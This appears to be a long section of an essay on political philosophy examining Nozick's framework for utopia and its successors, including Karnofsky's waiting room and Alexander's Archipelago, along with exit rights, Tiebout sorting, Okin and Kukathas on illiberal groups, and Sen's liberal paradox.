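Estlund, in *Utopophobia*, also disputes that understanding justice is valuable only as a guide to action. We value higher mathematics and cosmology whether or not they have any use, and he thinks a person who cares about justice is better off understanding what she cares about. This is a good reason for some philosophers to study ideals, but it doesn't help a minister decide about pensions and nurseries, and Estlund doesn't claim that it does. He even rejects Rawls's view that we must work out the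 ideal before we can deal with urgent injustice, so his position is compatible with Sen's.

Holbo thinks stating ideals openly has a practical use too. He takes the argument from the writer G. K. Chesterton, who observed that nobody can arrange a compromise between two people who won't say what they want. Politicians who ask only for what they think they can get may eventually forget what they wanted. But the aim they need to remember doesn't have to be a perfect society.

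### Searching with people who disagree

Gaus addresses his book especially to people who believe in perfect justice and want to know what it is. He advises them to live among people who disagree with them. In what he calls an open society, people with very different views of justice share some basic rules and are otherwise free to explore and criticise.

He thinks such a society searches better because people who look at a problem differently get stuck in different places. Suppose people order designs A to E by how they divide land. Someone more interested in how societies make decisions might put E next to B instead. She could then suggest E to people at B who had seen only C ahead of them.

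Gaus adapted this idea from the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In 2004 they proved that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers will do better than a group of the best individual solvers. The best tend to think alike, so they get stuck at the same point, while a random group is more likely to include someone who can get past it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little content, because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. One assumption is that somebody in the population can improve on any answer that is not the best. In Hong and Page's model, everyone also scores answers in the same way and recognises a better one when they see it. That is reasonable for van drivers looking for a shorter delivery route, since they can add up the kilometres. But if someone proposes E, her neighbours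 may not understand how it would work, or may understand it perfectly and score it at 30.

Gaus also uses a separate result about predictions. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose 60 people in a town would volunteer to clean the sewers, and three officials guess 40, 70 and 85. Their squared errors average 375 and the variance of their guesses is 350, so the squared error of their average guess is 25. That guess, 65, is off by 5. But the equation holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't show that more variety always helps. If the second official had guessed 190 instead of 70, the guesses would have been far more varied and their average would have been off by 45.

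Gaus accepts that diversity has limits, because the people who could teach us most are often the ones we find hardest to understand. A militant atheist and an evangelical Christian may each consider the other deranged. But the evangelical may listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. An idea can pass along this chain even though the people at its ends would never discuss it with each other. It may change on the way, or stop at someone who finds it ridiculous. Gaus offers no guarantee that good ideas travel further than bad ones.

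Wiens suspects that the open society is itself an ideal, and that pursuing it could also get in the way of greater justice. Gaus replies that on Wiens's definition, almost any choice of the best available option would count as an ideal. Gaus adds that he doesn't claim any one set of open institutions is best. But he does want certain rules to apply to everyone, as Nozick did.

People can test some rules more easily than others while sharing a society. Gaus recalls that students in the 1960s adopted new sexual norms among themselves, and that much of America eventually followed. They could not do the same with property unless they retreated to a commune, because people who trade and live together need to agree about who owns what. A group may therefore have to live apart to try out new property rules. Nozick wanted many such groups so that people could filter out bad communities by leaving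 them. Gaus thinks that dividing into like-minded communities is a mistake, because people would lose touch with those who could show them where they had gone wrong.

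## How would a society made of many communities work?

The like-minded communities that worry Gaus come from Nozick's *A Framework for Utopia* (1974), the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick first asked what would happen if people could live in any world they could imagine, and then how close real people could get to that.

### Worlds made to order

In Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, you can create any world you like by imagining it and the people who live there. Those people can then stay in your world or imagine their own and move there, and so can the people they imagine. Nozick calls a world that everyone is free to leave an association. He calls a world that some people cannot leave an "east-berlin", after the city whose wall kept its residents in.

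An association is stable if everyone in it chooses to stay, meaning that nobody there can think of another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. Nozick uses stability to explain what it means for utopia to be the best world for each person in it. Bader points out that this test relies on the members' own standards and covers only their institutions. People could live under the best institutions they can think of and still be miserable because they are lonely, for example.

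If Otto creates a world in which he is king and nine farmers give him half their harvest, the farmers can imagine the same world without him, in which they keep everything. All nine would rather live there, so they leave, and Otto is left alone. The same thing happens to a group of any size if the rest would be better off without it.

Otto could try to prevent this by imagining nine farmers who want nothing more than to serve him and so would never leave. Nozick therefore adds a rule against imagining people in a way that you know will make them prefer your world or its ruler to any other, whether by definition or through their upbringing. He proposes to close further loopholes as people find them. Real communities also teach people what to want, and nobody can prevent that just by changing a thought experiment.

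### Why no group breaks away

In a stable association, no smaller group of members could all do better by setting up on their own. Otto's world fails this general condition. Nozick relates the condition to the core of a game, which in game theory is the set of all ways of sharing things out that no group can improve on for all its members by withdrawing with what it has.

Suppose it takes two people to work a plough, so one farmer alone grows nothing, but any two can harvest 12 sacks of grain. Whether three farmers stay together depends on how much all three can harvest together.

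| Harvest for all three | Equal share | Share for each of two who leave | Can the three stay together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 sacks | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| 15 sacks | 5 | 6 | No |

However the three farmers divide 15 sacks, at least one pair gets 10 or fewer in total, and that pair could leave and share 12. The farmer they leave behind can then offer one of them 7 sacks to change partners and keep 5 for himself. Whoever is left out can make a similar offer, and so on, so the core is empty. Nozick notes that people in this situation might stay where they are because they can't agree on which group to form or how to divide the proceeds.

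Nozick also tries to work out what members would receive. No association will admit someone who takes more from the others than she gives them. If a doctor's arrival is worth 100 to a village, the village will give up at most 100 to have her. But if it offers her only 60, another village that needs her just as much can offer 70, and further offers will push the figure towards 100. The villages can't agree to keep their offers low, because she can always imagine another village. Nozick concludes that all members of a stable association receive their marginal contribution, the difference their presence makes to the others, as workers do in economists' model of a competitive market.

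Nozick's argument gives good reason to think that nobody can take more than they contribute, but weaker reason to think that everybody receives their full contribution. If three farmers harvest 21 sacks together and any two of them would harvest only 12, each contributes 9, and giving all three their full contribution would take 27 sacks. Yet 7 sacks each is a stable division, provided that larger groups don't produce more per person. Nozick calls his argument intuitive and doesn't offer a formal proof.

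Members can also agree to ignore contributions and take equal shares, and anyone who disagrees moves elsewhere. But Nozick admits that the principle a world agrees on might be "quite atrocious". A stable association can therefore seem horrible to everyone except its members.

People can also gain more from a community than its other members give up to provide it. For example, people who provide good company usually enjoy it too. Nozick infers that nobody would create a world of inferior people to be its most valued member. He expects people to choose neighbours with different but equally great talents. This is a generous view of human nature. Some singers would rather be the best voice in a village choir than an average one at the opera, and many would if Hanson is right about how much people care about rank.

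### Does any world last?

Nozick doesn't prove that stable associations exist, and he gives a case in which they don't. Suppose a community's total wellbeing equals the square of its population, and members share it equally. Ten people have a total of 100, or 10 each, while twenty people have 400, or 20 each. People always do better in a larger community, so they keep leaving for one, and no community of finite size is stable.

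His definition of stability is also circular, as he recognises. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine a better one that is itself stable. Suppose a couple can imagine only two worlds, one by the sea and one in the mountains. She prefers the mountains and he prefers the sea. If the mountain world is stable, she will leave the sea for it, so the sea world isn't stable. If the mountain world isn't stable, she has nowhere better to go, so the sea world is stable. Both answers are consistent, and the definition gives no reason to choose between them. Bader considers the circle harmless because we can spell out the condition one world at a time, but in this example we would never finish, since each world's stability depends on the other's.

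### From imagined worlds to real villages

In the real world, people can't create the neighbours they want by imagining them. Someone who wants to live in a silent, vegetarian village in the mountains may find only three other people who do. Moving is costly, communities affect one another, and some hide from their members what life is like elsewhere. Nozick accepts all this, and also that meeting most of a model's conditions can be worse than meeting fewer, as in the theory of the second best. So he makes only a tentative case for what he calls the framework, a wide range of communities that people can reshape, leave, or join if the members admit them.

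With a limited number of communities, most people will find only a rough fit. Ruth, Omar and Ilse's favourite societies lie at points 0, 2 and 4 on Karnofsky's line. If there are only enough people for two communities, at points 1 and 3, each of the three lives one step from their favourite and scores 4 out of 5. That beats the average of 3.67 from a single society at point 2, but Omar is worse off because he would have scored 5 there. Nozick claims that more people can come close to what they want, and that can be true even if a few people get less of it.

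The communities don't have to be free internally. They can restrict books, regulate sex or share all income, and a small communist community can refuse to let a member keep her wages and stay. Nozick thinks a nation may not impose such rules on its citizens. In a small community, people can't avoid meeting those who break its rules, whereas citizens of a nation can usually live without seeing how everyone else behaves. A community's members may also own its land together. Nozick admits that he can't settle what a village may do if they don't. If the majority may ban nudity on the public streets, it is hard to see why it may not also ban anyone who isn't wearing a badge to prove that they gave to the poor.

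A central authority would stop communities from invading each other, resolve disputes they can't settle peacefully, and protect people's right to leave. Nozick leaves its form open and says he has nothing special to add about how to control a body with that much power. He also doesn't guess what the communities would be like after 150 years. He expects no change in the first ten minutes, because anything worth admiring would have to grow out of many people's choices over a long time.

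Nozick calls this environment a meta-utopia, since people use it to try out utopias. Under Bader's stricter definition, a framework is a meta-utopia only if the members of every association in it consider their own association the best. By that standard, setting up the framework makes a meta-utopia possible but doesn't create one.

Nozick hoped that utopians who disagree about everything else could agree on the framework. Existential utopians want a certain kind of community to exist for those who like it, and missionary utopians hope to persuade everybody to join theirs. Both can support the framework. Imperialistic utopians, who would force everybody into one pattern, will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. As Bader points out, they can still found a community and run it on their own principles. That won't satisfy them, because they also care how everyone else lives.

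### Trying instead of designing

Nozick wanted more than one argument for the framework. One is that the best life differs from person to person. Another is that goods have to be traded off against each other, and he sees little reason to think that everyone would accept the same trade-offs. If communities offer different mixes of goods, each person can choose the one closest to their own priorities. He expects opponents to call this the smorgasbord conception of utopia, and replies that they must prefer a town with one restaurant serving one dish.

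Nozick has a further argument for people who still believe that one kind of society is best for everyone. They need to find out what it is like, and he describes two methods. With a design device, people think about the best society, settle on a description and build everything to match it. With a filter device, they start with many candidates and eliminate the ones that fail some test. The result depends on the candidates and on what the test rejects.

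Filtering out bad designs usually takes less knowledge than producing a good one. Someone who couldn't plan a good town can still tell when she wants to leave one. Suppose that 3 per cent of the designs people think of are good, and that nobody knows in advance which ones. A planner who builds one design has a 3 per cent chance of success. If a hundred groups each build a different design, the chance that at least one is good is about 95 per cent. But about 97 of the groups will spend some time in a bad community, and a good one helps them only if they hear about it and can join or copy it.

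Nozick also expects the candidate communities to improve. People copy and modify the communities that do well, and after living somewhere decent, they reject places they would once have tolerated. They can also keep records and retry a failed design when conditions change, whereas a species can't easily recover a mutation it has lost. Design still has a role, because any group of "visionaries and crackpots, maniacs and saints" can draw up a plan and look for volunteers.

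Nozick equates the framework with the minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, but the filter argument doesn't support anything so specific. Bader notes that a larger state might do better, for example by making it cheaper to move. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) finds Nozick's account of utopia interesting whatever one thinks of the minimal state. That seems right, since a social democrat who wants a tax-funded health service everywhere could still want many communities to experiment with schools and property.

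### Four doors and a way back

Karnofsky found only one arrangement somewhat satisfying, and it is closer to Nozick's imagined worlds than to Nozick's real villages. It relies on technology that would be available to digital people, Karnofsky's term for people whose minds run on computers. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to Karnofsky's four worlds. These range from today's world without its clearest evils to a world of constant pleasure. Anyone can add a door, including one that opens onto another waiting room.

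Each person chooses a door and how they will get to choose again. Ruth might decide to remember the waiting room and return to it whenever she silently recites a pass code. Omar might prefer to forget the room and return after ten years, free to resume his old life or try another door. Those who remember the room can't reliably convince those who have forgotten it, so Ruth can't spoil Omar's decision. People live long enough to spend about two periods of 60 to 70 years behind each door.

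The protocol is Karnofsky's main addition to Nozick's framework. In Nozick's version, people who never think about leaving never choose again, but the protocol requires Omar to choose every ten years. Nozick believes a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, whereas both of Karnofsky's sample protocols include a way back.

However, because Omar forgets, he may put up with ten bad years that Ruth would have ended in a week. Karnofsky also doesn't explain who else lives behind the doors. If Omar marries and then chooses another door, he may leave behind a wife who has no idea where he went. Or she may be a character invented to keep him company. In Nozick's model, she would at least have the same right to leave as he does.

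### The rules of the Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the central authority much more to do in his 2014 post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. He began with a problem that individual freedom doesn't solve. When he was on a diet, his colleagues kept leaving doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he always took one. He was free not to eat them, but he would have been better off in a lounge without doughnuts, which he couldn't create by himself. But if people may ban everything that harms them indirectly, each group will try to ban its opponents' way of life. Alexander proposed letting groups make their own rules in different places.

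In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Most colonies have a charter that sets out their ideals and system of government, and they admit only people who agree with it. One might have an absolute monarch and another a direct democracy. A united government called UniGov enforces some common rules:

- Communities may not make war on each other. They all pay for a joint army, which stops any invader.
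- They may not impose serious costs on others, for example through carbon emissions.
- They may not send media into a community that doesn't want it.
- They must let people leave. UniGov flies anyone who asks to another community for free, and burns the city of anyone who tries to stop them.
- They must follow UniGov's laws on raising children, and let it teach every child about the other communities.
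- People who benefit from a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid its taxes may have to pay extra tax elsewhere.

UniGov also runs a capital that admits everyone. This fills a gap in Nozick's framework, which gives people a right to leave their community but no right to enter another, so the right to leave is of little use to someone whom every other community rejects. The tax rule addresses what people owe a community that paid for their education, a question Nozick raised but left open. Alexander suggests that they might pay UniGov instead of their old community, so that a lesbian who has fled a conservative Christian island doesn't have to support it.

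| | Nozick's framework | Waiting room | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a community | Any group that finds willing members | Anyone | Any group large enough to sustain a colony |
| How people choose again | They leave, subject to any contract they signed | By pass code or after a set time | They ask UniGov for transport |
| Where they can always go | Nowhere in particular | Any of the doors | The capital |
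| Who enforces the rules | A central authority whose form is open | Unspecified | UniGov and its army |

UniGov has a lot to decide, although Alexander describes it as doing very little. Carbon emissions are a fairly easy case. But if an island complains that a casino on the next island is ruining its young men, UniGov has to judge whether that counts as harm, even though the islands were supposed to make such quarrels unnecessary. UniGov would make these judgements while also controlling the only army.

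### What does the filter keep?

All three arrangements rely on people leaving communities that don't suit them. Leaving eliminates bad communities only if good ones are better at attracting and keeping members.

A community's size is a poor guide to how good it is. A commune that recruits 100 people a year and loses 20 per cent of its members annually will settle at 500 members. A village that recruits 5 people a year and loses 2 per cent will settle at 250. The commune is twice as large, but its members stay for an average of five years, compared with fifty in the village. Some good communities may also disappear. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and now have a handful. They declined partly because they had no children, so their decline is weak evidence of whether they lived well.

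The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1978 essay in which Nozick used Israel to test how many people would choose socialism if they also had a reasonably attractive alternative. Israelis could choose whether to live in a kibbutz, a community whose members shared property and work, and about 6 per cent of adults did. This is fair evidence that most Israelis preferred something else, although many of them had presumably never tried living in a kibbutz. It doesn't show that the kibbutz was bad for the 6 per cent who chose it.

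How long people stay is a better guide, but people can stay in a community even though they would rather live elsewhere. Bader lists several reasons for this besides the cost of moving. Forty families might all prefer to live by a lake, but only if the others come too, and nobody wants to go first. A woman may wrongly believe that the community she would like best is about to collapse. A gambler may repeatedly resolve to leave the casino town but fail to do so.

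A community can also keep people by changing what they want. As Bader interprets Nozick's definition, a community would count as utopian if it brainwashed everyone into loving it, or if it killed everyone who was dissatisfied. Nozick's theory of rights forbids murder, but he wanted the case for the framework not to depend on that theory.

The rules for leaving affect which communities survive. In Karnofsky's world of constant pleasure, residents who can leave whenever they recite a pass code may never do so, because they are never dissatisfied. The world would then look like a complete success because nobody left. If all residents had to return to the waiting room after ten years, they could consider whether to go back with the pleasure switched off. Choosing to go back would be better evidence that the world is good for them, but not conclusive, since addicts also go back to drugs that harm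 them.

Rules between communities also matter, and Nozick's ban on conquest is a sensible one. It stops aggressive neighbours from eliminating a village of pacifists that is an excellent place to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the objection that competition without any rules would teach people more, because it would reveal which communities can defend themselves. But anyone who sets up a filter has to decide which failures should count.

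Nozick thought the ultimate purpose of designing utopias was to produce communities people would choose. If a good community is one that its members want to live in when they know the alternatives, the framework should be fairly good at finding it. But if some ways of life are better for people regardless of what they think, the framework works only when people notice whether they are living well or badly. People notice hunger and fear within days, but they may take thirty years to notice what a school failed to teach their children, who may be running the school by then.

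## Would people really be free to choose their community?

Nozick's framework relies on the right to leave, but that right does little for someone who can't afford to move, or who grew up without learning that there was anywhere else to live.

### Choosing a town

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, the economist Charles Tiebout (1956) worked out when people could get the public goods they want, such as parks and policing, by choosing a town. If a government asks people how much they want a park and taxes them according to their answers, a shrewd resident will understate his wishes and enjoy the park at his neighbours' expense. People reveal more about what they want when they move. A couple with children picks a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course. Each town's budget ends up matching what its residents want, even if the council hasn't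 tried to please them.

Tiebout's model rests on seven assumptions, and most of them fail to some extent.

| Assumption | In practice |
|---|---|
| People have fixed preferences and move freely to the town that suits them best | Moving costs money and friendships, and towns shape what people want |
| They know how towns differ in taxes and services | They know a few towns, often by reputation |
| There are many towns to choose from | People with unusual tastes may find none that suits them |
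| Jobs don't limit where people live | Most people need to live near their work |
| One town's services don't affect another town | Smoke and crime cross boundaries |
| Each town has a size at which its services cost least per resident | This is roughly true where something is scarce, such as space on a beach |
| Towns below that size seek residents, and towns above it try to lose some | Small towns do advertise, but few politicians call their city too big |

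Tiebout knew he had described an extreme case. If lifeguards won higher wages, he noted, people who didn't care about beaches would have to decide whether lower taxes elsewhere were worth the cost of moving. He also considered a version with unlimited towns, where everyone could find a perfect match, but each person might end up as his own municipal government.

People do respond to local conditions, though. If Tiebout was right, more people should move into a neighbourhood when its air gets cleaner, and Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, found strong evidence that they do.

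Laws can have a similar effect. *Migration Responses to State Abortion Policy* (Molina, Siegal and Choi, 2026) studied moves between American states from 2006 to 2019, when many states banned abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. A 20-week limit cut the number of people moving to a state by about 9 per cent but had no significant effect on the number leaving. Women aged 65 and over also avoided these states, so some people probably cared whether they agreed with the law, not just whether they might need an abortion.

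In 2022 the Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion completely, and 13 soon did. In *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?*, Dench, Lifchez and colleagues (2025) used mail-forwarding requests to estimate how many residents these states lost because of the bans. The net loss was 4.3 people per 10,000 residents each quarter in the first year. In an article for the website Econofact, the researchers put the total for that year at about 128,700 people.

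That is less than 0.2 per cent of the population. Yet in a 2024 survey that Dench and colleagues cite, 62 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they definitely or probably wouldn't live in a state that banned abortion. Far more people seem to dislike a law than move because of it, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The survey covered only young adults, and people who moved in because they liked the bans would reduce the net loss.

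Suppose moving would cost a family €15,000, and they expect to spend ten years in their next home. Moving is then worthwhile only if the best alternative is better for them than their present town by more than €1,500 a year. The expense of moving may also explain why Molina and colleagues found an effect on arrivals but not on departures. People who are moving anyway, perhaps for a job, have to pay for the move wherever they go, so a fairly small difference in laws can decide their destination.

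Competition for these people can help those who stay. A better school attracts newcomers and teaches the children who already live in the area. But a council can offer a tax break only to new arrivals, much as phone companies keep their best prices for new customers.

Nozick's admirers tend to accept the problem and look for ways to make leaving easier. A post on the blog A Thousand Nations, *The Framework is Libertarian, But Any Community Within It Need Not Be* (2009), recommends creating more places to go, including settlements at sea. Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, thinks the main weakness of Nozick's framework is that it doesn't fully account for how hard it is to change systems. He wants entrepreneurs to make changing easier by offering alternatives to one institution at a time, as Uber did with taxis. That can work for taxis because passengers can switch without leaving home,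 but it is much less help to someone who wants different property laws.

### Raised to stay

Tiebout took people's preferences as given, but communities bring up children and shape what they will want. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas accepts this. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), a review of his book *The Liberal Archipelago*, describes his picture of a liberal society as a sea with many islands. Each island is an association that makes its own rules and enforces them on its members, and those who won't comply leave or face exclusion. Kukathas thinks this arrangement is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs, whether or not they chose them.

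The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought this gave too much power to whoever runs the island. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), she wrote that Kukathas judges a way of life by whether the people in it are prepared to acquiesce. She objected that a woman may acquiesce because she has no power, or because she has learned almost from birth that she is inferior.

One of her examples is Israel's Ultra-Orthodox community, whose schools taught boys almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic. She asked what would become of a boy with no aptitude for religious study who might have been a mathematical genius, or a girl who longed to study the Torah and did not want children. Nobody would stop either of them from leaving at eighteen, but the boy would have to compete with people who had ten more years of mathematics.

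Forced marriage shows the disagreement most clearly. Kukathas thinks the state should annul such a marriage if the bride appeals for help, but should otherwise leave the community alone. Okin replied that a family has many ways to stop a daughter from appealing. Kukathas thinks a right of exit protects people from being held against their will, and that it doesn't matter whether they have the confidence or education to use it. Okin thought people who lack these are not really free to leave. In a later passage that Ben-Porath (2010) quotes in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, she wrote that a person's right to leave the group they were born into must override any right of the group.

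In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) agrees with Okin that feminism and the toleration of minority cultures conflict. But he thinks toleration should usually take priority, and complains that she says little about why it shouldn't. He doesn't want the state to subsidise minority groups or give them special rights, so he would not defend public money for the schools in her example.

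There is good reason to be cautious about intervening, because a state with the power to reform minority families may use it badly. Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their parents for decades, and many officials believed they were giving those children a better life. Outsiders can also misunderstand a minority's practices. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents that school would not corrupt them. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as a sign of subordination.

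This is a better defence of leaving adults alone than of letting a community decide what its children learn. Every upbringing rules out some later choices, and a boy who starts studying the Torah at twenty will probably never catch up with those who started at five. But a child can study the Torah in the morning and still learn algebra in the afternoon, so a community that refuses to teach him any algebra is making a choice for him that it could have left open.

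Ben-Porath thinks that a right to leave a community does little for its members on its own, but that forcing communities to change can destroy them. Both problems arose in the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Its leader sent some young men away, others left by choice, and many struggled with unemployment and drugs. Later, after allegations of rape and forced marriage, officials removed 439 children and young women from the sect's ranch, in some cases against the women's stated wishes.

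Ben-Porath would protect people's basic rights inside such groups and put more effort into what she calls entrance paths, which help adults who leave the group find work, friends and a part in civic life. This would have helped the young men a great deal, but it would do less for a woman who has never considered leaving because nobody told her she could.

### Smoke, weapons and sermons

Communities can also harm outsiders. Suppose a village opens a dye works that earns it €100,000 a year and costs a fishing village downstream €150,000. The fishers can leave, but then the filter eliminates their village instead of the one causing the harm.

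A central authority can correct this by making the dyers pay for the damage. They would then close the works, because it would lose €50,000 a year. This is a good answer when someone can trace the harm and put a price on it. Nozick didn't say how his central authority should measure such losses.

Weapons are a harder problem. If one village raises a militia, its neighbours may do the same, and all of them end up poorer and no safer. A joint army like the one in Alexander's Archipelago removes much of the need for militias, but it can't stop a community from secretly developing a virus that could kill people everywhere. Preventing that would require inspectors to enter communities that had done nothing wrong, including some whose founders wanted above all to be left alone.

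Persuasion is less clearly harmful. Missionaries who convert half the monks in a monastery may ruin it, but the converts may be glad the missionaries came. Alexander's ban on unwanted media would protect the monastery but also keep the monks from hearing arguments that might change their minds.

### The prude and the lewd

Some people object to how their neighbours live even when it does them no harm. As an earlier example showed, separate communities can then satisfy people less than a single society would. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that letting people decide their own private affairs can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another possible outcome.

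His example involves a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men he calls Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because the thought of Prude reading it delights him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book:

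1. Prude would rather leave it unread than read it, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
2. Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude reads it" is better than "Lewd reads it".

Every outcome is now worse than one of the others. Sen proved that no rule for social choice can always avoid this if it allows people to have any preferences, follows those preferences whenever everyone agrees, and gives at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

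The same thing can happen between communities. Suppose a strict village and a lax village each decide whether their shops open on Sundays. The strict village gains 1 point if its own shops close and 3 points if the other village's shops close. The lax village gains 1 point if its own shops open and 3 points if the other village's shops open.

| Strict village's shops | Lax village's shops | Strict village's score | Lax village's score |
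|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | 1 | 1 |
| Closed | Closed | 4 | 0 |
| Open | Open | 0 | 4 |
| Open | Closed | 3 | 3 |

Each village gains a point by following its own customs, whatever the other does, so they end up in the first row with 1 point each. Both would prefer the last row, in which each village lives by the other's customs. When the villages choose separately, each controls its own life but does not get much of what it wants.

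The villages could agree to swap customs, but then each would have to check that the other was keeping a bargain it hated. Nozick offered Sen a different reply, arguing that a right to decide something takes it out of collective choice rather than requiring society to rank the outcomes in a particular way. If Lewd has the right to read the book, nobody else needs to ask whether the world would be better if he didn't. This removes the contradiction, but both villages would still prefer the last row.

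Perhaps we should ignore some preferences about other communities, but we would have to say which ones. It seems reasonable to tell the strict villagers that their neighbours' shopping is none of their business, but much less reasonable to say the same to people who object because the next village beats its children. Deciding which preferences to ignore therefore requires a view about what communities may do to their members.

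### Who keeps the house?

The framework needs rules about property too, and these affect which communities survive. Suppose nine farmers who each earn €20,000 a year share their income equally with a dentist who earns €100,000, so each of the ten receives €28,000. If the dentist leaves, the farmers get €20,000 each. If they then admit five poor newcomers who earn €6,000 each, everyone's share falls to €15,000, and the farmers have a reason to leave as well.

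Wolff argues in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia* that communities which redistribute a lot will not last long if the rich can leave with their property and the poor can join. They would have to restrict both, which might destroy the generosity that attracted people. Some changes would also be hard to reverse. Farmers who sell their land to start a business may later find that land has become too expensive for them to return. Wolff therefore expects the variety of communities to collapse into something like nineteenth-century capitalism, even if nobody wants that.

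The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Israel's kibbutzim shared income equally for decades, partly because members who left couldn't take a share of the property. Most kibbutzim have since introduced unequal pay. But the Amish have grown from several thousand people a century ago to around 400,000 within American capitalism. They have large families, and most of their children, who usually leave school at about fourteen, stay in the community. Their example answers Wolff but raises Okin's objection, because the short schooling that helps the community last also makes it harder to leave.

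Wolff accepts that a larger state would rule out some ways of life, since people who want to be self-sufficient may be unable to pay its property taxes. So the framework may well be more neutral than the alternatives, but it still needs a rule for what the dentist may take with her when she leaves. If she can take everything she has earned, communities that share will find it hard to keep her, but if she has to leave with nothing, she may be unable to go.

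Nozick could let each community write its own terms and have members sign them. But someone born in a commune hasn't signed anything, and a person who signed at twenty may not have known what she would want at fifty. The central authority has to decide how far to hold such people to the terms, and no answer suits every kind of community equally well.

### Open borders and closed ones

A community can try to protect itself by closing its borders to newcomers and outside ideas. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) classifies possible worlds with advanced AI by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas can move between them.

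| | Borders are closed | Borders are open |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures are strong | Each community lasts, but people can't leave | Many distinct communities last, and people move freely |
| Cultures are weak | Communities lose their identity and stagnate | One culture absorbs all the others |

Ramsahoye favours the world with strong cultures and open borders, but it may be hard to maintain. In a section he wrote for the article, Aaron Aggarwal points out that the defences that keep a dominant culture out also trap members and suppress dissent. Opening the borders frees the members but exposes the community to takeover. Ramsahoye thinks AI could make both dangers worse. A powerful state could aim propaganda at each person's weaknesses, while a closed community could screen every incoming message.

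Aggarwal hopes that communities can defend themselves selectively, though he calls it an open question whether they can. For example, a village could block propaganda written to exploit a reader's fears but let through letters from former residents. Someone would have to decide which was which, and village leaders have an obvious reason to classify the most persuasive letters as manipulation. It also isn't always a loss when a culture shrinks, because open borders are meant to let people leave a cruel sect once they hear about life elsewhere.

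Limits on newcomers also restrict leaving, because everyone who leaves one community has to go somewhere. If no land is free and every community admits at most 2 per cent of its population each year, at most 2 per cent of people can leave in a year, however generous the laws on leaving are. Ramsahoye therefore wants legal guarantees of entry as well as exit, and a way for dissatisfied groups to found new communities.

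### What every community would have to accept

A framework that took these objections seriously would need several guarantees, each of which some communities would resist.

| Guarantee | Reason | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, help with settling in, and at least one place that admits anyone | Leaving is expensive, and other communities may refuse newcomers | People who don't want to pay taxes for it |
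| Schooling that would let a child live elsewhere | Children don't choose their community | Groups that keep their young by teaching them little |
| Protection from violence and forced marriage | People under threat can't easily ask for help | Groups that give parents or husbands complete authority |
| Payment for pollution, and inspections for dangerous weapons | Harm crosses borders | Communities that want no contact with outsiders |
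| Enough property to start again after leaving | A penniless member can't go | Communes that own everything jointly |

Nozick's minimal state could provide few of these, because it may not tax people to pay for schools or resettlement. Ramsahoye would go much further and replace today's sovereign states with something like a democratic world federation, which could intervene without violence in communities that trap their members. He would also contain cultures that try to take over the rest, and perhaps eliminate them if nobody could defend against their methods of persuasion.

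A monastery, a casino town and a commune could all meet the guarantees in the table without changing their daily routines very much, so the guarantees don't require a world as uniform as Walden Two. But they do put a person's ability to choose above her community's ability to survive unchanged. That is a substantive view about how people should live together, and Kukathas rejects it. A framework with these guarantees is a partial vision of the good society, and it becomes more complete as the guarantees get stronger. For example, the Amish can carry on much as they do now if the framework requires schooling until fourteen, but they may not last as a community if it requires schooling until eighteen, with lessons on how to live anywhere else.

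The framework could exempt communities that object, as the Supreme Court did in 1972 when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But the children lose schooling because of an exemption their parents asked for.

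## When is it worth keeping options open?

A girl who stays at school until eighteen can still become a farmer, but one who leaves at fourteen will find it much harder to become a doctor. If nobody knows yet which job would suit her, that is a reason to keep her in school, even if farming seems slightly more likely to. In the 1970s economists worked out how much keeping options open in this way is worth, and philosophers later applied the idea to the future of humanity.

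### The forest and the ring road

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines when to develop wild land whose future value is unknown. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Both papers conclude that the usual cost-benefit analysis leads planners to destroy too much.

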